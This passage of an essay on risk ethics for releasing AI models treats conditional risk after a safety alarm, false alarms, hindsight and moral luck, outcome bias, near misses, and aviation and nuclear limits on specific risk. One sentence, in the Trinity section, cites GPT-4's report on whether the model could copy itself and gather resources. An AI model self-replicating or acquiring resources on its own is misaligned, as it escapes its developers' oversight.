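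In the main treatments, participants sometimes got an unexpected opportunity to change their allocation. They learned that the winning ticket was one of their own ten, but not which one. The computer's tickets could no longer win, so only an even split of the participant's tickets would give both families the same chance from that point on.

Participants who had previously made only advance decisions revised 68.3 percent of their allocations when they got this opportunity. Across all four main treatments, the most common pattern, at 44.3 percent of cases, was to equalize the overall chances at first and switch to an even split later. Participants equalized the overall chances and kept to that allocation in only 17.2 percent of cases. Experience with both kinds of decision did not make the switch less common.

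The switch makes a fair allocation unfair. Suppose the computer gives the first family all ten of its tickets, and the participant gives the second family the other ten. Each family has a 50 percent chance. But if the participant splits the second family's tickets evenly between the families whenever one of those tickets wins, the first family's overall chance rises to 75 percent.

One explanation is that people want equal overall chances but give in to temptation once they know more. Such people should want to rule out later changes. Another explanation is that people follow a simple rule, such as "make the chances equal now," and want to be free to follow it again later. To test these explanations, Andreoni and colleagues let 72 participants choose whether to keep the option to revise later. They gave it up 40.6 percent of the time, kept it 30.2 percent of the time, and otherwise said they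 didn't care.

Those totals seem to favor the first explanation, but the people most inclined to switch generally did not want to bind themselves. Participants who had switched from equal overall chances to an even split at both earlier opportunities kept the option to revise more than half the time and gave it up only 17 percent of the time. Those who had never revised gave it up more than 65 percent of the time, perhaps to avoid entering the same numbers twice. When participants deliberately kept the option, they used it 85.4 percent of the time.

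The experimenters also asked 46 people to write instructions in advance for what should happen if one of their tickets won. They asked for an even split in 57 percent of the instructions and for equal overall chances in only 16 percent. When asked to explain their revisions, some switchers wrote things like "Same as before." Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most switchers were following a simple rule they endorsed at both times.

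How students divide a $10 donation is weak evidence of how people would react to a dangerous machine, and a rule's popularity doesn't make it right. But the switchers did not think the original odds settled the matter, even when they had set those odds themselves. A company that responds to an alarm by quoting its release-day risk estimate should expect many people to be unconvinced.

### Companies that would rather not know

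A serious objection to the conditional-risk standard is that it penalizes companies for looking for evidence. Suppose two companies release identical models, and only one installs the alarm. The other gets no warning, so its risk estimate stays at 0.2 percent and it never has to shut down its product. The company with the alarm has a 6.5 percent chance of having to do so, probably because of a false alarm.

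Suppose running the model after the third month brings in $1 billion, all of which goes to the company, and a catastrophe would cost society $100 billion, of which the company would pay $10 billion. The alarm is worth about $95 million to society on average. But even after an alarm, the company would expect to make $754 million by continuing, so a duty to stop costs it about $49 million on average and gives it a good financial reason not to install the alarm.

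Avoiding information is sometimes justified. Bradley and Stefánsson note that someone who wants to use a coin toss to treat two people fairly should avoid finding out how it landed before deciding which person gets heads. Knowing the result would make the procedure unfair. The company has no such excuse, because the alarm would help it prevent a catastrophe.

Judging companies by the evidence they ought to have gathered is difficult because nobody knows what a test would have shown if the company never ran it. A regulator could assume the worst and treat the second company as if its alarm had sounded. The company would then install the alarm, because it would have to stop without one but could continue in 93.5 percent of cases with one. But the assumption would be a fiction, since the model's risk on the available evidence would still be 0.2 percent. The regulator could also always imagine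 a further test that might have found something.

It seems better to treat the failure to test as a fault in itself. On release day, the company could have chosen a plan with a 0.04 percent risk and instead chose one with a 0.2 percent risk. Judging that choice doesn't require guessing what the alarm would have done. This approach also limits the duty to test, because an alarm worth $95 million to society is not worth installing if it costs $200 million.

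Regulators can also reward testing. In the version with a 10 percent chance of a flaw, a company is allowed to release its model if it has an alarm, but not otherwise. Testing also doesn't raise the estimated risk on average. A company that expects its estimate to rise should raise it now, so the possible later estimates average out to the original 0.2 percent.

### False alarms and second checks

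Stopping on every alarm means withdrawing 4,900 sound models to catch 1,600 flawed ones. Withdrawing a sound model isn't necessarily a mistake, since the company couldn't tell at the time whether the model was flawed. But it deprives people of something useful, and the company can reduce that loss by pausing to check again when an alarm goes off.

Suppose a second check has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent. Of the 6,500 models that set off the alarm, 4,975 pass, including 320 flawed ones. Their conditional risk is 0.64 percent, which is still too high, so one clean result is not enough to restart them. About 4,486 pass another check, including 64 flawed ones, and the risk falls to 0.14 percent. About nine in ten of the sound models that caused false alarms can therefore return to use. The total risk across all releases is 0.046 percent, slightly higher than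 the 0.04 percent if the company had never restarted any of them.

A second clean result adds little if the errors in the repeat checks are not independent. A flawed model that passes the first repeat check may pass the next one for the same reason, so the company would do better to use a different kind of test.

A fixed limit can also stop a system that is worth running despite the danger. At a risk of about 2.5 percent, continuing is better on average if the harm would be less than about 41 times as large as the benefit. Weighing harm against benefit justifies a limit of 0.5 percent only if the harm is about 200 times as large as the benefit. This is a good objection to using one number for every product, but a weaker one to the standard itself, which does not specify what makes a risk acceptable. However, a company looks suspicious if it discovers that its limit was too strict only after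 an alarm, so it should decide on any exceptions beforehand.

### When stopping is dangerous too

Suppose hospitals have come to rely on the model and have dismissed the staff who did its work. Withdrawing it suddenly after an alarm would then carry a 3 percent chance of an equally serious disaster. The total risk of a plan to stop on an alarm becomes 0.04 percent plus 6.5 percent of 3 percent, or about 0.235 percent, which is worse than the 0.2 percent risk of continuing whatever happens. Both plans meet the limit at the start. After an alarm, however, the company must choose between a 2.5 percent risk from continuing and a 3 percent risk from withdrawing, both far above the limit.

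At that point the company should take the less dangerous course and keep the model running while it arranges a safer way to stop. Forbidding both courses would be useless, because the company has to take one of them. Taken strictly, though, the conditional-risk standard would have forbidden the release, because the release had a 6.5 percent chance of leading to a situation with no acceptable option.

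That is too strict as a general rule. Many reasonable surgical operations carry a small chance of a complication that makes both continuing and stopping dangerous, and patients accept this because the operation improves their overall prospects. A more plausible version requires the company to do what it reasonably can before the release to avoid such a situation, and to choose the least dangerous course if no option meets the limit. If the hospitals keep enough trained staff to reduce the risk from a sudden withdrawal to 0.1 percent, the company can withdraw the model after an alarm without exceeding its limit, and the total risk of releasing the model falls to about 0.047 percent.

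## Judging a decision by how it turned out

A company that withdraws a sound model after a false alarm may look timid a year later, while one that ignores an alarm and has no accident may look shrewd. On the hindsight view, both impressions are correct because the outcome determines whether the decision was right. Few philosophers accept this view without qualification. But some think people ought to do what is in fact best, even when their evidence favors another choice, and some think a careless person who kills somebody is more to blame than an equally careless person who by luck kills nobody.

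### A doctor with three drugs

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a doctor, Jill, whose patient John has a skin complaint that is unpleasant but not dangerous. Drug A would relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure John completely and the other would kill him, but Jill has no way of telling which is which. If a cure gives John a life worth 10 on Rüger's scale, partial relief 9.9 and death 0, then A has an expected value of 9.9, while B and C have 5 each. Jill should obviously prescribe A, even though she is certain that it is not the best drug for him.

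"Ought" has two meanings here, which correspond to Parfit's distinction between what is wrong relative to the facts and what is wrong relative to the evidence. Relative to the facts, Jill ought to prescribe whichever drug is the cure, but relative to her evidence, she ought to prescribe A.

The objective "ought" differs slightly from hindsight, because people judging in hindsight usually consider only what followed the option somebody chose. John feels better after taking A, so in hindsight Jill's choice looks fine, although objectively she should have given him the cure. Conversely, if the medicines assistant injures ten users but prevents twenty other injuries by catching mistaken prescriptions, the ten injuries make the release look wrong even though withholding the assistant would have been worse. Showing that a decision was objectively wrong requires knowing what would have happened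 otherwise, which nobody can observe.

Michael Zimmerman once held that people ought to do what is objectively best, but Jackson's case changed his mind. In his 2008 book *Living with Uncertainty*, he argues that a conscientious person never knowingly does something that is wrong overall. A conscientious doctor in Jill's position would prescribe A, knowing that another drug is better. If it were wrong to do less than the objective best, she would knowingly be doing wrong. Zimmerman concludes that it isn't wrong, and that people ought to choose the option with the best prospects on the evidence available to them. Belief without evidence isn't enough, so a doctor who has persuaded herself for no good reason that B is the cure acts wrongly in prescribing it, even if John recovers.

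Peter Graham, who defends the objective view, argues that conscientious people sometimes knowingly do wrong. A conscientious doctor would accept the certainty of slightly wronging John, by depriving him of a full cure, to avoid an even chance of committing the terrible wrong of killing him. This reply is consistent, but it means the objective view offers little guidance when somebody has to choose. Jill still decides by weighing how bad and how likely each mistake would be, much as Zimmerman recommends, and under the objective view she has to call her choice wrong afterward.

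The objective "ought" is more useful for giving advice. As Judith Jarvis Thomson pointed out, people who answer the question "What ought I to do?" don't confine themselves to what the questioner already knows. A colleague who knows that B is the cure will tell Jill to prescribe B. Zimmerman can reply that Jill's evidence changes as soon as her colleague speaks, but the colleague had a reason to speak because B was the better drug all along. Accident investigators also want to find out what would have prevented the harm, whether or not anybody could have known it. But a company about to release a model can follow the instruction "do whatever is in fact safest" only by collecting more evidence, and at some point it has to stop and decide.

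### Two careless drivers

Even someone who accepts all this about Jill may feel that blame should depend partly on results. In a pair of 1976 papers, Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel used the term *moral luck* for the idea that a person's moral standing can depend on things outside their control.

In an example from Nagel, a truck driver has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, everyone, including him, will blame him for the child's death. Another driver with equally bad brakes who meets no child will blame himself only for neglecting them. Most people also believe that nobody is to blame for what they could not control, and neither driver controlled whether a child ran out. This belief contradicts the belief that the first driver is more to blame, but both are hard to give up.

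Williams considers a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that a horrified passenger does not, which Williams calls *agent-regret*. Friends will try to console him by saying it was not his fault, but they would think less of him if he agreed too quickly.

Williams's main example is a painter loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti. He cannot know beforehand whether he has the talent, and Williams thinks that only success could justify the choice to himself. Turning out to be a bad painter would prove him wrong, but an injury on the voyage would not, because it would leave open whether he had the talent. The distinction is useful for AI developers too, since a project can fail because of an unrelated power cut or because its central idea was mistaken. But Williams concedes that even a successful Gauguin may be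 unable to justify his choice to the family he left. A developer whose gamble succeeds may also be unable to justify it to people who bore the risk without agreeing to it.

One reply to Nagel is that results affect blame only because they are evidence of carelessness. Nobody can see how carefully a driver maintains his brakes, and drivers who hit people are, on average, worse than those who don't. On this view, if the two drivers were equally careless, there is no reason to blame one more than the other. Zimmerman replies that the driver who kills someone is responsible for more things, including a death, but is no more to blame than the other driver.

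Susan Wolf agrees that the two drivers deserve equal blame from others, but she thinks the unlucky one should respond differently. If he remarked that he had been no more careless than thousands of other people, he would be right, but he would show a serious defect of character. Unlike the lucky driver, he owes the family an apology and probably money. On this view, outcomes change what people owe and how they ought to feel, but not how wrong the act was. This fits most people's view that Endörfer's injured farmer should receive something even if nobody wronged him. Likewise, two companies that skip the same safety check before releasing similar models deserve the same reprimand, but only the company whose model hurts somebody has victims to compensate.

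Other philosophers, such as Michael Moore, accept moral luck. They argue that if luck in results cannot affect blame, then luck in circumstances can't either, and a person who was never tempted to steal deserves no more credit than a thief. Nagel himself worried that removing everything due to luck would leave nothing to judge. But one can exclude luck in results without excluding luck in circumstances, because the two drivers made the same choice and differ only in what happened afterward, while the thief and the untempted person made different choices, whatever the reasons.

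Courts punish a would-be murderer more heavily if the victim dies, which seems to judge the offender by hindsight. In 1989 David Lewis offered an ex ante argument for the practice by comparing it to a lottery in which every equally guilty offender runs the same risk of the heavier sentence. The offenders are treated equally in the sense that they face the same prospects when they act. Lewis was not sure that such a lottery would be just, and it deters poorly when the harm is rare. If careless releases lead to disaster one time in ten, nine out of ten careless developers escape the penalty.

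### The first atomic test

The Trinity test of July 1945 is a harder example than any of these because so much was at stake and the good result was, in a sense, guaranteed. The physicists who wanted further work on whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere gave two reasons: "the complexity of the argument" and its lack of satisfactory experimental foundations. Häggström dates their written report to 1946, a year after the test, so the people who approved the test had the physicists' conclusions but not this document. The physicists still wanted more work after seeing that the test had not ignited the atmosphere.

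The laws of physics rule out a self-sustaining chain reaction in nitrogen at those temperatures, so there was never any physical chance of ignition. Any probability above zero described only what people knew. On the objective view, then, the danger of ignition gave nobody a reason to cancel the test. But anyone who approves the decision on that ground would have to approve it just as much if nobody on the project had ever thought about ignition. Assigning three physicists to the problem made the decision better, even though it didn't change the result.

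On the evidence-based view, whether the decision was justified depends on how probable ignition seemed and how much harm a delay would have done. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped if the chance of ignition were greater than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, later insisted that the calculations had shown ignition to be impossible and that no such probability was involved. If Compton's limit was real, it allowed about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people. A defender could say that the war was killing thousands of people a day, so even a short delay might have led to as many deaths. But this is true only if the bomb would shorten the war, and the comparison excludes everyone who would never have been born if ignition had occurred.

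It also assumes that the figure was reliable. If the calculation had one chance in a thousand of containing a serious mistake, and the chance of ignition given such a mistake was 1 percent, that alone would add a risk of one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's limit. American physicists made a serious mistake in 1954, when they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react in a hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll. They expected the bomb to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, and it released 15 million. The case against the Trinity decision is that those responsible took an irreversible step while a question about the survival of everybody on Earth was, by the investigators' own account, not fully settled. Whether that made the decision wrong depends on how strong the calculation already was in July 1945, and people who were there disagreed about this.

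Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. In its technical report, the company judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but said more research was needed to characterize the risks fully. It released the model, and no catastrophe followed. The comparison is fair for the decision itself, but each new AI model may have abilities that the last one lacked, whereas nitrogen behaves the same way in every test.

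### The operation and the drawbridge

People find it difficult to judge a decision on the evidence once they know how it ended. They tend to rate the same decision more highly after a good result than after a bad one, a tendency called *outcome bias*. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988. In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions, some of which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. The students rated the successful decisions higher, even though they tended to say that results should not affect their judgment.

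Twenty students is a small sample, and since each saw both endings, some remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided both problems by showing each of 692 people online a single version of one case. In the case, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. He has the operation, and participants learn either that it succeeded or that it failed. They then rate the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

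Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was wider when a physician had made the decision (1.81 against 0.45) than when the patient had (1.76 against 0.90). The decision looks sound on the stated facts. If the higher life expectancy applies to those who survive surgery, the operation offers an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, compared with 10 without it. Participants knew about the 8 percent risk in both versions, so they learned nothing new about the choice when the patient died on the operating table.

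Most participants would not have regarded this as an error. When Aiyer and colleagues asked whether the outcome should count in evaluating the decision, the average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only 44 people clearly said no. Some may have been thinking of possible outcomes instead of the actual one, but many people apparently endorse something like the hindsight view. Even the 44 who said no rated the decision higher on average after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96), though with so few people the size of that gap is uncertain. No group rated the decision without learning the result, so the experiment can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

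Knowing that a bad outcome happened can also make it seem more predictable than it was, which *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* calls *hindsight bias*. This matters in negligence cases, where jurors have to judge a defendant's care by what was foreseeable at the time.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested the effect with 76 Stanford undergraduates, who heard a half-hour recording with slides about a new drawbridge. In winter, ice and debris could get stuck under the bridge and flood the riverbank. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost $1 million, so hiring an operator was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, but had never reached the height of the new bridge.

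Some students heard the evidence as members of a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The others heard it as jurors, after the city had decided against hiring and a flood had damaged a bakery in the first winter. Kamin and Rachlinski told the jurors to estimate the risk from what the city knew when it decided.

| | Favored the precaution |
|---|---|
| Planners, before any flood | 6 of 25 (24 percent) |
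| Jurors, after the flood | 15 of 26 (57.7 percent) |
| Jurors with a warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56 percent) |

Three-quarters of the planners therefore made a choice that most jurors considered negligent. The warning, in which the judge reminded jurors that hindsight is always perfect and asked them to imagine other ways events could have gone, made almost no difference. Kamin and Rachlinski note that earlier methods that did reduce the bias required people to state reasons why things might have gone differently, not just think about it. In *I Knew It All Along*, however, Conklin (2022) considers a pre-jury instruction a promising remedy.

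The students decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate and receive instructions about the burden of proof. The planners may also have been the ones who erred. Kamin and Rachlinski allow that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialized, in which case the jurors' estimates could be closer to the truth. The experiment shows that the two groups disagreed for no reason the law allows, but not which group had the better estimate.

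### The optimist and the pessimist

The jurors had some reason to raise their estimate, because a flood in the first winter is evidence about how often floods occur. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 5 or 15 percent, an average of 10. A flood is three times as likely if the risk is 15 percent, so after a flood in the first winter the average should rise to 12.5 percent. But the jurors were wrong to hold this evidence against the city, which did not have it when it made its decision.

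An outcome is stronger evidence for one risk estimate over another when the probabilities they gave it differ more. Suppose a company asks two equally credible assessors to examine a planned AI release. The optimist puts the risk of serious harm at 0.1 percent and the pessimist at 10 percent. If the release does serious harm, the odds become 100 to 1 in the pessimist's favor, because the pessimist gave that outcome 100 times the probability the optimist did. If it does not, the odds become only 1.11 to 1 in the optimist's favor, because the optimist gave that outcome a probability of 99.9 percent and the pessimist gave it 90 percent. Ten harmless releases with the same estimates would bring the odds to about 2.8 to 1.

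| Result | Odds | Estimated risk of the next release |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | even | 5.05 percent |
| One harmful release | 100 to 1 for the pessimist | 9.9 percent |
| One harmless release | 1.11 to 1 for the optimist | 4.8 percent |
| Ten harmless releases | 2.8 to 1 for the optimist | 2.7 percent |

After ten releases without an accident, the company's estimate is still 27 times as high as the optimist's. About 44 harmless releases would carry as much evidential weight as one harmful release. These figures apply only if the releases are similar and their risks are independent. The tenth harmless release of a chatbot provides little evidence about the first release of a system that can run a laboratory.

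One harmful release does not always discredit an optimist. Suppose the optimist put the risk of disaster at 0.1 percent and the pessimist put it at 10 percent. If the company had good reasons at the start to trust the optimist 1,000 times as much as the pessimist, the odds after one disaster would still be 10 to 1 in the optimist's favor. How the case came to attention also matters. Among 1,000 releases that each carry a true risk of 0.1 percent, the chance that at least one does harm is 63 percent. A journalist who finds that one and concludes that its developer must have underestimated the risk has ignored the other 999, among which the pessimist would have expected about 100 disasters.

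Judging by results wrongly approves careless developers more often than it wrongly condemns careful ones. Suppose 1,000 careful developers each run a 0.1 percent risk of causing harm and 1,000 careless ones each run a 10 percent risk. Judging by results would condemn about 100 careless developers and one careful one, and would approve about 900 careless developers and 999 careful ones.

The Trinity explosion was hardly a test of whether the atmosphere could ignite; better physics settled that question. Someone who could not decide in 1945 whether ignition was impossible or had a probability of three in a million would have learned almost nothing from the result, because a safe explosion was only 1.000003 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second.

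### Near misses

A *near miss* is an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had people rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Both students and NASA employees and contractors rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different. In further studies, people who knew of a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

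Experience with real hazards offers little protection against judging decisions by their outcomes. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a study in which 142 pilots read about colleagues who were not qualified to fly on instruments but took off in doubtful weather. The participants treated close calls much like uneventful flights. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports similar research by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin. In an imagined scenario, people whose homes had escaped a flood by chance bought less flood insurance than others, and some bought none. Professional risk analysts did the same.

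People may learn from luck even when there is plainly nothing to learn. In the experiments reported in *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, participants guessed coin tosses and then bet on how many of the next five they would get right. A bet on at least zero correct guesses paid 25 cents, and the prize doubled with each additional correct guess required, up to $8 for all five. However well someone had guessed before, the bet with the highest average return was at least three, which paid $2 half the time. People who had guessed well at first still made riskier bets.

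When a technology may be dangerous, outcomes can help show how risky it is, but a near miss is evidence of danger even though nobody was hurt. Suppose the pessimist puts the risk of harm at 10 percent per release and the optimist at 0.1 percent, and both agree that a dangerous malfunction hurts somebody half the time. Near misses are then as likely as injuries, so the pessimist gives a near miss a probability of 10 percent and the optimist 0.1 percent. Starting from even odds, one near miss makes the odds 100 to 1 in favor of the pessimist, as an injury would. A company that records it as another harmless release will instead move the odds to 1.11 to 1 in favor of the optimist.

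The calculation changes if something more dependable than luck prevented the harm. If a tested safeguard stops 99 malfunctions in 100, even the pessimist's 20 percent malfunction rate leads to harm in only 0.2 percent of releases. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* explains that researchers call a near miss "resilient" when people see it as proof that precautions worked and "vulnerable" when they see it as luck. People take substantially fewer precautions after hearing about a resilient near miss. A vulnerable one leaves them about as cautious as if they had heard nothing, which is far too weak a reaction if the near miss is as informative as an injury.

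Managers can partly change this. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports on a study of two decades of in-flight anomalies on unmanned NASA missions, which found that the agency was more likely to recognize near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. The pharmacist who noticed the medicines assistant's dangerous dose before anyone took it had reported a near miss, and the company's engineers should have treated it almost as seriously as if a patient had been hospitalized.

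## Limits on conditional risk in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight

American rules for aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight limit the danger if something goes wrong, as well as the average risk. The aviation rule covers flights with an unnoticed fault, the nuclear rule covers reactors running while equipment is known to be out of service, and the launch rule covers a failure that has not happened yet. Strictly speaking, only the nuclear rule limits conditional risk, which is the risk given what people have learned.

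### One catastrophe in a billion hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers in the United States. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised the main regulation on aircraft systems, 14 CFR 25.1309, defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Such a failure must be "extremely improbable," meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the working life of all airplanes of that type. No single part's failure may cause it, however reliable the part.

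Engineers usually translate "extremely improbable" as about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour of flight. The number comes from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide that manufacturers don't have to follow. It is an average, which engineers calculate by dividing the number of times they expect the failure to happen over the lives of all the airplanes by the total hours those airplanes will fly.

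British regulators derived the figure from their work on the Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of these to aircraft systems, which gave a target of one in ten million flight hours for all such failures. They then assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that target, or one in a billion. The FAA has kept the number because airplanes designed this way, with backup systems and engineering judgment as well as calculations, have had an acceptable safety record.

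### Taking off with a hidden fault

In 1991, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with an undetected contaminated valve in a thrust reverser, a device that redirects an engine's thrust to slow the airplane after landing. The contamination and a later short circuit together caused the reverser to deploy in flight, and the crash killed 223 people. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the proposal that led to the new rule, cites this accident because the existing regulations did not stop an airplane from flying with a hidden fault when one more failure would cause a disaster.

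The 2024 rule has extra requirements for any catastrophe that two failures could cause together, if either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding another layer of protection is impractical. It must also keep within two limits:

- While any one hidden failure is present, the average risk that further failures cause the catastrophe must be "remote," which the guide puts at about one in 100,000 per flight hour.
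- For each further failure, the probabilities of all the hidden failures that could combine with it must add up to no more than one in 1,000.

The average limit still applies. If q is the probability that a hidden failure is present and r is the hourly risk while it is, the average hourly risk is roughly q × r. A design at both new limits would have an average risk of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸, ten times the average limit. If q is 10⁻³, r can be at most about 10⁻⁶.

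The FAA's guide gives the example of an imaginary system with several such combinations of failures and an average flight of two and a half hours. Together, these combinations cause a catastrophe about 0.9 times per billion hours, so the system meets the limit on average risk. But two of its hidden failures break the new limits.

| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Time between checks | 1,000 hours | 10 hours |
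| Probability of being present by the next check | 4 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hourly risk of catastrophe while present | 1 in 10 million | 3 in 100,000 |
| Contribution to average hourly risk | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Problem | present too often | too dangerous while present |

The manufacturer can fix failure A by having mechanics check for it every 250 hours, which lowers its probability to one in 1,000. More frequent checks would make failure B rarer but no less dangerous, so the manufacturer would have to fix it by using more reliable parts or redesigning the system.

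A design can pass even if a hidden failure makes it 10,000 times as dangerous as the average limit allows. The FAA accepts this because flights with a hidden failure should be rare. A manufacturer can choose a stricter test and show that a catastrophe is extremely improbable even if the hidden failure has already happened. A manufacturer that does so doesn't have to show that it has eliminated the failure as far as practical or minimized the time it stays hidden.

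The calculations depend on mechanics actually making the checks, so where necessary the manufacturer must list them as mandatory maintenance.

### The dispute over specific risk

*Specific risk* is the risk to an airplane under particular conditions, such as a hidden failure, rather than the average risk over all flights. In *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Transport Airplane and Engine Issue Area* (2006), the FAA asked a working group to find a consistent way to handle specific risk, because earlier groups had made conflicting recommendations. The group paid particular attention to flights on which an airplane is one failure away from catastrophe.

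The FAA's *Meeting Minutes* (2008) record that representatives of Boeing and GE Aviation questioned whether the group's members had agreed on its report. Boeing's representative also asked whether the group wanted to require probability calculations for flights with equipment known to be broken. An FAA official replied that the group only wanted a policy for cases where somebody used such calculations. Six organizations, including Boeing, then voted to accept the report, and nobody voted against it.

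The FAA's 2022 proposal would have applied the one-in-1,000 limit to every significant hidden failure unless the manufacturer could show that this was impractical. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would include failures that could cause an accident only in combination with several others. The FAA agreed and kept the binding limit only for catastrophes caused by two failures together. Boeing wanted the limit to apply to each hidden failure separately, but the FAA chose to limit the sum of their probabilities. Under Boeing's approach, ten hidden failures that each had a one-in-1,000 probability could all combine with the same second failure, and the chance that at least one was present would be about 1 percent.

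Checking more often can be dangerous if mechanics have to take complicated equipment apart between flights. Sometimes it is safer to wait until the airplane reaches a suitable maintenance facility. For hidden failures outside the binding limit, the FAA therefore lets manufacturers exceed one in 1,000 if they show that meeting it is impractical and keep the exposure as short as they can.

### Why the average is not enough

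Expected deaths alone can't justify a separate limit on specific risk. If failures A and B contribute equally to the average risk, they will kill the same number of people in the long run, even if A is common and fairly harmless while B is rare and dangerous.

One reason to limit conditional risk is that nobody can estimate very small probabilities reliably. According to the FAA's guide, data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, and a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable. Checking such an estimate against operating experience would take too long. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour about once every 333 years. Even if the true rate were ten times as high, the fleet would probably go decades without one. But mechanics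 who check for failure A should find it about four times in every 1,000 inspections, so airlines can soon tell from inspection records whether that estimate is roughly right.

Small probabilities are especially doubtful when engineers get them by multiplying larger ones. Suppose a pump fails once in 100,000 hours and its backup is out of action one time in 10,000. If the two are independent, both are out of action once in a billion hours. But if one pump failure in 1,000 has a cause that also disables the backup, such as contaminated fluid, both are out of action about 11 times in a billion hours. The FAA's guide treats failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. The rules do not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, so the manufacturer cannot comply by calculating that a common cause is unlikely.

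Fairness to the people on a particular flight is another reason to limit specific risk. Passengers on an average-length flight with failure B have about a one-in-13,000 chance of disaster, compared with one in 450 million on the average flight, and the safety of other flights does not reduce their risk. On the ex ante view, they have no special complaint unless somebody finds the fault and the airline flies the plane without fixing it. Steuwer could say that they have a special complaint from the start, as in his dust-cloud example.

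### A reactor with a generator out of service

Nuclear engineers summarize a plant's risk by its *core damage frequency*, roughly the probability per year that the reactor's fuel overheats and suffers serious damage. A plant with a low yearly figure can still have a few days of much higher risk while a pump or an emergency generator is out of service. Engineers often know exactly which equipment isn't working because they have switched it off for repair.

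For this reason, 10 CFR 50.65(a)(4) requires operators to assess and manage any increase in risk before starting maintenance. A plant's license also sets *completion times*, which limit how long the plant can operate with certain equipment unavailable before it has to shut down or take other precautions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports that plants and industry groups have typically asked for longer completion times or less frequent equipment tests. It expects them to use probabilistic risk studies in preparing these requests.

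The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.177 explains how to evaluate these requests. Its basic measure is the extra probability of core damage during one outage:

added probability = (frequency during the outage − normal frequency) × length of the outage

The guide generally treats an added probability below one in a million as small. Suppose a plant's normal core damage frequency is 2 in 100,000 per year and rises tenfold while an emergency generator is out of service. A two-day outage adds just under one in a million to the probability of core damage, but a 14-day outage adds about seven in a million. If the longer outage happened once a year, the yearly total would rise by about a third, to 2.7 in 100,000, so someone looking only at that figure might not be very concerned.

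A limit on the added probability alone would allow a plant to spend an hour at a core damage frequency of nearly 1 percent per year, more than 400 times its normal level. Operators therefore also need to watch the risk at each moment, which many do with software called a risk monitor. They also have to consider the danger of shutting down, because a reactor still needs cooling afterward and the broken equipment may be needed for that cooling.

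Airlines face a similar choice when they know a piece of equipment is broken but the airplane could fly without it. If the equipment affects the risk of a serious accident, the FAA says the airplane may need a limit on how long, or how many times, it can fly with it broken.

### Measuring how close an event came

In its Accident Sequence Precursor program, the NRC calculates after an event how close a plant came to core damage. Analysts give the equipment that failed a failure probability of 1, and the equipment that worked its usual probability of failing.

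Suppose a storm cuts a nuclear plant off from the power grid and one of its two emergency generators doesn't start. The other generator starts, and nothing else goes wrong. If the second generator normally fails one time in 50, and the plant's last backup fails one time in 20, the probability of core damage given the storm and the first failure was one in 1,000. The event was harmless in hindsight and, judged at the start of the year, too unlikely to matter much. The precursor calculation is more useful for preventing the next accident because it measures how much protection was left.

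The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the probability of core damage, given that event, is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid and left only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Nobody was hurt, but the NRC's analysts put the probability of core damage at about six in 1,000.

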